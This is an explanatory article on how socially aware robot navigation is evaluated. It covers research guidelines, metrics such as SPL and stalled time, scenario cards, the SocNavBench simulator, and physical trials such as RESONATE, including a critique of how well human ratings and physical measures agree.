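*A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) sets out a shorter test with four properties. The robot detects people and puts their safety first, causes little disturbance or confusion, shows where it intends to go, and resolves conflicts considerately even when this hinders its own task. The survey treats the first two properties as the minimum. A robot that treated people only as moving obstacles would fail this test even if it never hit anyone.

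### From field data to benchmarks

Francis and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which each kind of study supplies something the others need. Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building for a month and records every trip. The recordings show that it often stops when somebody walks towards it in a narrow hallway. The researchers write a rule to find these stops and measure how common they are, a step the guidelines call issue discovery. They then test with volunteers in a laboratory hallway whether it helps if the robot moves aside earlier.

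If a problem is common and researchers can reproduce it, they describe it as a scenario that other laboratories can set up. A set of scenarios with agreed measures forms a benchmark, and a public benchmark with success criteria and a ranking of entries is called a challenge. Attempts to solve the challenge expose new problems, and researchers take the improved robots back into buildings to collect more data.

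Issue discovery should focus on frequent or dangerous problems, and finding these takes far more driving than most developers report. Francis and colleagues mention deployments of 1,000 kilometres on a university campus and more than 3,000 kilometres at Google. They also describe SACSoN, a dataset collected by a robot vacuum cleaner that drove 58 kilometres over 75 hours and met people more than 4,000 times. For part of that time, the developers encouraged the robot to drive closer to people. They later reversed that objective to train a more considerate policy on the data.

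With 4,000 encounters, researchers can begin to measure problems that occur about once in a thousand. The five campus runs at Temple University covered 574 metres. Trials that small will usually miss rare problems, though they can reveal common ones.

### Rules for trials with real people

Three of the guidelines apply specifically to physical trials:

- **R1, preserve safety:** Researchers should use a safety layer, which is software that blocks dangerous moves, or have someone ready to stop the robot. This matters most when they switch off part of a policy to see what it contributes, because the remaining parts can behave in unexpected ways. Without either safeguard, such tests belong in a simulator.
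- **R2, respect participants:** Researchers should protect people's privacy and time and obtain informed consent. Academic studies may need approval from an ethics board, and companies should review privacy early.
- **R3, have a clear objective:** A trial costs money and exposes people to risk, so researchers should know beforehand what they want to learn and how they will use the data.

R2 is difficult to apply in a field trial because a robot in a busy lobby records people who never agreed to take part. Asking them all first would make the trial more like a deployment. The guidelines mention the privacy of people the robot's sensors record, but don't explain how to get consent from a passing crowd.

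These guidelines are advice for researchers and don't replace product safety standards. The main international standard for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards and reduce the risks. ISO later began revising it to cover service robots more broadly. ISO 10218, the better-known standard for industrial robots, received a major update in 2025 but doesn't apply to service robots in homes or public places. A robot could meet a safety standard and still be unpleasant to share a corridor with, so a developer needs to test against both the guidelines and the safety standards.

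### What to measure

Francis and colleagues recommend reporting as many of 19 standard measures as possible. These include collisions with people and walls, time to reach the goal, path length, jerkiness, the smallest distance to a person and the shortest time to collision. Two of the measures help detect freezing. Stalled time is the time the robot spends barely moving, and failure to progress counts the periods when it gets no closer to its goal.

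A robot needs to be good at ordinary navigation too, but a measure designed for empty buildings can penalise considerate behaviour. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, is a common example. For one run,

$$\text{SPL} = S \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)}$$

where $S$ is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the shortest possible distance and $p$ is the distance it drove. If the shortest route is 10 metres, a robot that drives straight between two people in conversation scores 1. A robot that takes 12.5 metres to go around them scores 0.8. Francis and colleagues therefore want every social benchmark to include measures of social behaviour as well.

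Many measures depend on a threshold, which researchers should choose to suit the setting and then report. The guidelines define one of these, "space compliance", as the share of the path on which the robot is closer to a person than the threshold, so a higher score would mean worse behaviour, although the name suggests the opposite.

Francis and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of results, for example as a histogram, because an average can hide a few very close passes. In Habitat 3.0, the robot's average following distance was on target even though about half the runs ended in a collision.

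R1 calls for someone who can stop the robot, but the 19 measures don't include how often that person did so, which is an important omission.

As a rule of thumb, the guidelines suggest at least 30 trials with a physical robot, though they say researchers who know how much their results vary can work out a better number. By the calculation used for the MIT trial, 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. Thirty runs are also too few to distinguish reliably between policies with similar success rates. If one policy succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs and another in 60 per cent, with 30 runs each, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors.

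Familiarity with the robot can distort any of these measures. Some people at the symposium described robots that had long avoided hitting their developers but then hit visitors. The developers investigated and concluded that they had probably learned to keep clear of the robot without noticing. A policy trained with cooperative simulated people is especially likely to perform better around people who do this, because they behave much like the simulated ones.

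### Scenarios that other laboratories can repeat

The guidelines also explain how to describe an encounter so that others can recreate it. A "scenario card" records the scenario's purpose, the layout of the space, the robot's task, what the people are supposed to do, the measures of success and the ways a run can fail. Francis and colleagues fill in a card for a robot and a person approaching each other head-on, and list 17 example scenarios, from blind corners to crowds crossing the robot's path.

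A card should leave room for unexpected behaviour. If the person stops to answer the phone, the encounter is still a head-on approach, and researchers who collect field data shouldn't discard it. The card also shouldn't require one solution, such as the robot stopping, when moving aside would work just as well.

The cards build on *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, which Pirk, Lee and colleagues developed largely at Google. It has five scenarios: a head-on approach, a crossing where the robot waits, a crossing where the person waves the robot through, a narrow doorway and a blind corner. Each run took 15 to 45 seconds. Immediately afterwards, the participant spent 20 to 40 seconds rating four or five statements, such as "The robot obstructed my path", on a scale from 1 to 5.

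Pirk and colleagues tested a standard planner ten times in each scenario at each of two locations. They found similar average ratings at both locations and took this as a sign that other laboratories could repeat the tests. The largest gap is for the crossing where the robot waits, with averages of 2.1 and 1.3, but the 1.3 is probably a mistake because the ratings on the four questions behind it average about 2.2. With that correction, the two locations differ by no more than half a point in any scenario.

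Another problem with the doorway scores shows why Francis and colleagues recommend checking questionnaires repeatedly. The researchers reversed the ratings for negative statements so that a high score always meant good behaviour, but they also reversed a positive statement, "It was clear what the robot wanted to do". Participants gave this statement 4.4 out of 5 at the first doorway, which became 1.6 after the reversal. If the statement is printed correctly, the doorway's average should be 2.6 instead of 1.9.

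The protocol could clearly detect a large improvement. In the head-on approach, the standard planner averaged 2.2 over 20 runs, while a version that had learned from 300 expert demonstrations averaged 4.3. The evidence that different people give similar ratings is weaker, because it comes from only three participants. Their overall averages ranged from 2.5 to 2.8, but their ratings of how clear the robot's intentions were ranged from 2.2 to 3.4.

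Xiao and colleagues later used a questionnaire from this line of work in the Performer-MPC pilot. The 2022 protocol already included the faulty blind-corner question about whether the robot stopped. The researchers used the pilot's results to revise the questionnaire for their next study.

### A benchmark without reactions or ratings

SocNavBench, the simulator that replays recorded pedestrians, takes nearly the opposite approach to Pirk's protocol. It needs no participants or raters, so developers can run it as often as they like. Biswas and colleagues write that, ideally, everyone who met the robot would rate it, in thousands of trials at many locations. Because this is impractical, their program calculates scores automatically from distances, times to collision, speed and smoothness.

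The 33 episodes are crowded, with an average of 44 pedestrians in each. Biswas and colleagues used them to compare three well-known methods and a simple planner that ignores people.

| Method | Successful episodes | Episodes with a pedestrian collision | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social forces | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| ORCA | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| SA-CADRL | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Planner that ignores people | 9 | 23 | 1 |

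Biswas and colleagues suggest that SA-CADRL, the policy that completed ten runs at MIT without an intervention, failed here because it often met situations unlike those in its training, sometimes with more than three people close by. It probably also did worse because the replayed pedestrians didn't react to it, whereas its neighbours in training had helped avoid collisions. The researchers had adjusted ORCA to do all the avoiding itself, but used SA-CADRL as published.

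The comparison therefore shows how these methods cope with a dense crowd that ignores them. It can't predict how often SA-CADRL would hit real people, many of whom would step aside. Biswas and colleagues accept that their scores suit wide, busy spaces better than a hospital corridor or a supermarket aisle, where people normally make room for each other. They regard SocNavBench as a way to choose and tune methods before a trial with real people.

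Francis and colleagues similarly consider simulators in general useful for finding problems but no substitute for real-world tests. They recommend that simulators offer several kinds of pedestrian, including replayed and reactive ones, with realistic walking movements and varied behaviour. They also want simulators to calculate standard measures in the same way and make it easy for people to rate simulated runs. They began writing shared software to calculate these measures for different simulators and physical robots.

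The guidelines give much less detail on how to check the simulated people. They recommend validating simulators periodically, but set no test that a simulated pedestrian must pass and no limit on how far its reactions may differ from a real person's. A simulator could therefore meet all nine simulator guidelines and still have a large behavioural realism gap.

### Are human ratings essential?

Researchers at the symposium disagreed about whether an evaluation must include human ratings. Many considered them the gold standard because comfort is a feeling, which distance measurements can only capture indirectly. Others replied that good surveys are expensive and hard to design, and that some questions can be answered without them. For example, a developer can directly measure whether a policy can avoid a fast-moving obstacle. Ratings are also unsuitable for policies that may be too dangerous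 to run near people.

Pirk and colleagues describe an incident that strongly supports asking the person involved about the robot's behavior. At a blind corner, their robot drove onto a participant's foot. An observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant strongly disagreed that the robot had moved to avoid them and strongly agreed that it had nearly hit them head-on. The virtual-reality study by Agrawal's team also found that people rate a robot differently when they see it up close than when they see it from above.

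The case for physical measures would be stronger if they reliably matched people's ratings. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) tested this on 24 runs of a real robot around people. They calculated 11 physical measures for each run and asked 70 people to rate animations of the runs seen from above. A program then sorted the runs into two groups based on the measures, and separately into two groups based on the ratings. The researchers compared the two groupings using an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match.

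With all 11 measures, the index was −0.04, so together they reproduced the groups no better than chance. The researchers then tried all 2,047 combinations of the measures. The best combination had an index of 0.54 and used average speed, average distance to the nearest person, time spent in people's intimate and personal zones, and a score based on social forces.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search through 2,047 combinations is likely to find some that fit 24 runs well by luck. The researchers didn't test the best-fitting combination on new runs. The animations also made agreement more likely, because they showed only positions and movements, which are what the measures describe. A person in the room would also hear the motors and might worry about the robot hitting their feet. Even under these conditions, the measures captured smoothness poorly. Trepella and colleagues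 conclude that physical measures can help with early screening and that surveys should remain the final test.

A possible compromise is a program that learns to predict human ratings. Francis and colleagues considered such programs promising but not ready for general use. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) explores one, trained on human ratings of real and simulated runs, that scores a robot's whole path in context. A learned score would be inexpensive and repeatable, but the program would need new ratings whenever the robot, the setting or the people differed much from those in its training data.

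Most developers can use both kinds of evidence at different stages. They can use physical measures to eliminate bad policies in simulation before testing with people. Once a policy is safe enough for those tests, participants' ratings can reveal problems that the physical measures miss.

### A test that follows much of the advice

The guidelines have not yet produced a common standard. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics* notes that benchmarking remains unstandardised and that researchers can choose tests that suit the conclusions they want to present. But *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), a large physical benchmark from November 2026, follows much of the advice. It tested eight robot controllers in eight scenarios, with five runs of each combination, or 320 runs in total. Thirty participants rated the robot without knowing which controller was running.

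Ten cameras tracked everyone's position to within millimetres. The researchers report ethics approval and written consent, and they published the robot's and participants' paths along with the ratings. They also report why 42 runs failed: 24 ran out of time, eight collided with the surroundings, seven collided with a person and three had a software failure. In one scenario, a participant deliberately blocks the robot. Here too, operator interventions have no separate category.

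The results for a narrow turn, where a person comes out of the passage the robot is about to enter, show why ratings and physical measures should be used together. The researchers tested the standard planners MPPI and DWA with and without an added penalty based on social forces.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Average distance to nearest person | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 2.70 |
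| DWA with social-force penalty | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 2.38 |
| MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 3.85 |
| MPPI with social-force penalty | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 3.80 |

Of the four controllers, DWA with the penalty kept the greatest distance but had the lowest rating. In its failed runs, it stopped in the middle of the turn just as the person appeared. A benchmark that scored only distance would have ranked it first, and one that scored only success would have tied plain DWA with the best controller, although participants liked plain DWA much less. In a simple corridor pass, however, controllers that kept more distance generally received higher safety ratings.

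With five runs per combination, most of these differences could be due to chance. The only significant difference in ratings across the benchmark was in how natural the robot's movement looked in this narrow turn, where both versions of MPPI scored higher than DWA with the penalty. The participants were also young, averaging 27 years old, and most had some familiarity with robots.

*RESONATE* has a more serious limitation as a guide to simulator-trained robots, because it includes none. Trepella and colleagues had intended to test policies trained by reinforcement learning, but left them out because most of those trained with social rewards performed poorly in the real world and usually failed to navigate successfully. They give no figures for these attempts, so the finding is useful mainly as a warning.

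They excluded the policy from *Crowd-Robot Interaction* for a different reason. On the robot's own computer, it could make only one decision every two seconds. If the robot drives at its top speed of 0.6 metres per second and somebody walks towards it at one metre per second, the gap closes by 3.2 metres between decisions. The test area measured only four metres by five. A faster computer might solve this problem, but the problem would not appear in a simulator that pauses while the policy calculates.

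### Applying the rules to one trial

HA-VLN 2.0, which tested a four-legged robot in rooms with volunteers, followed some of the guidelines' advice. For example, Dong and colleagues compared several policies on the same robot and made well over 30 runs per condition.

Under R1, a reader would look for the safeguards, the robot's speed and any injuries. The paper does not report the speed or whether anyone was injured. Under R2, the reader would look for consent and ethics review. The paper describes runs among two to four volunteers who could move freely, but its ethics statement says that the study involved no human subjects, so it is unclear which protections applied to the volunteers. By comparison, Trepella and colleagues name the ethics committee and give the approval number in *RESONATE*.

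The trial had a clear objective, as R3 requires. It was meant to test whether training with avatars helps a robot among real people. But it couldn't fully isolate the effect of the avatars, because the length of the training directions changed along with them.

Following the guidelines on measures would have helped explain the failures. Separate counts of contact, close passes and lost robots would have shown why success fell when volunteers were present. Stalled time would have shown how long the robot paused, and a volunteer's rating could have helped distinguish a considerate pause from a confusing one.

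A scenario card would let other laboratories repeat the most revealing failure, in which a volunteer got up from a sofa and stepped into the robot's path. It might look like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Test how a household robot responds when a seated person gets up |
| Layout | A living room with a sofa beside the route to a table, and enough space to pass |
| Robot's task | Drive from the door to the table |
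| Person's behaviour | Sit until the robot is two metres away, then stand up and walk to the door |
| Success | The robot reaches the table without touching the person |
| Other measures | Smallest distance, time to collision, stalled time, interventions and the person's rating |
| Failures | Contact, a stall that outlasts the encounter, or an intervention |

The card doesn't specify whether the robot should stop, back up or go around, so researchers wouldn't penalise a policy for using a different solution. They could run the test with an avatar first and then with a volunteer, using the same distances and timing. That would make it easier to trace any difference in results to how the person reacted.
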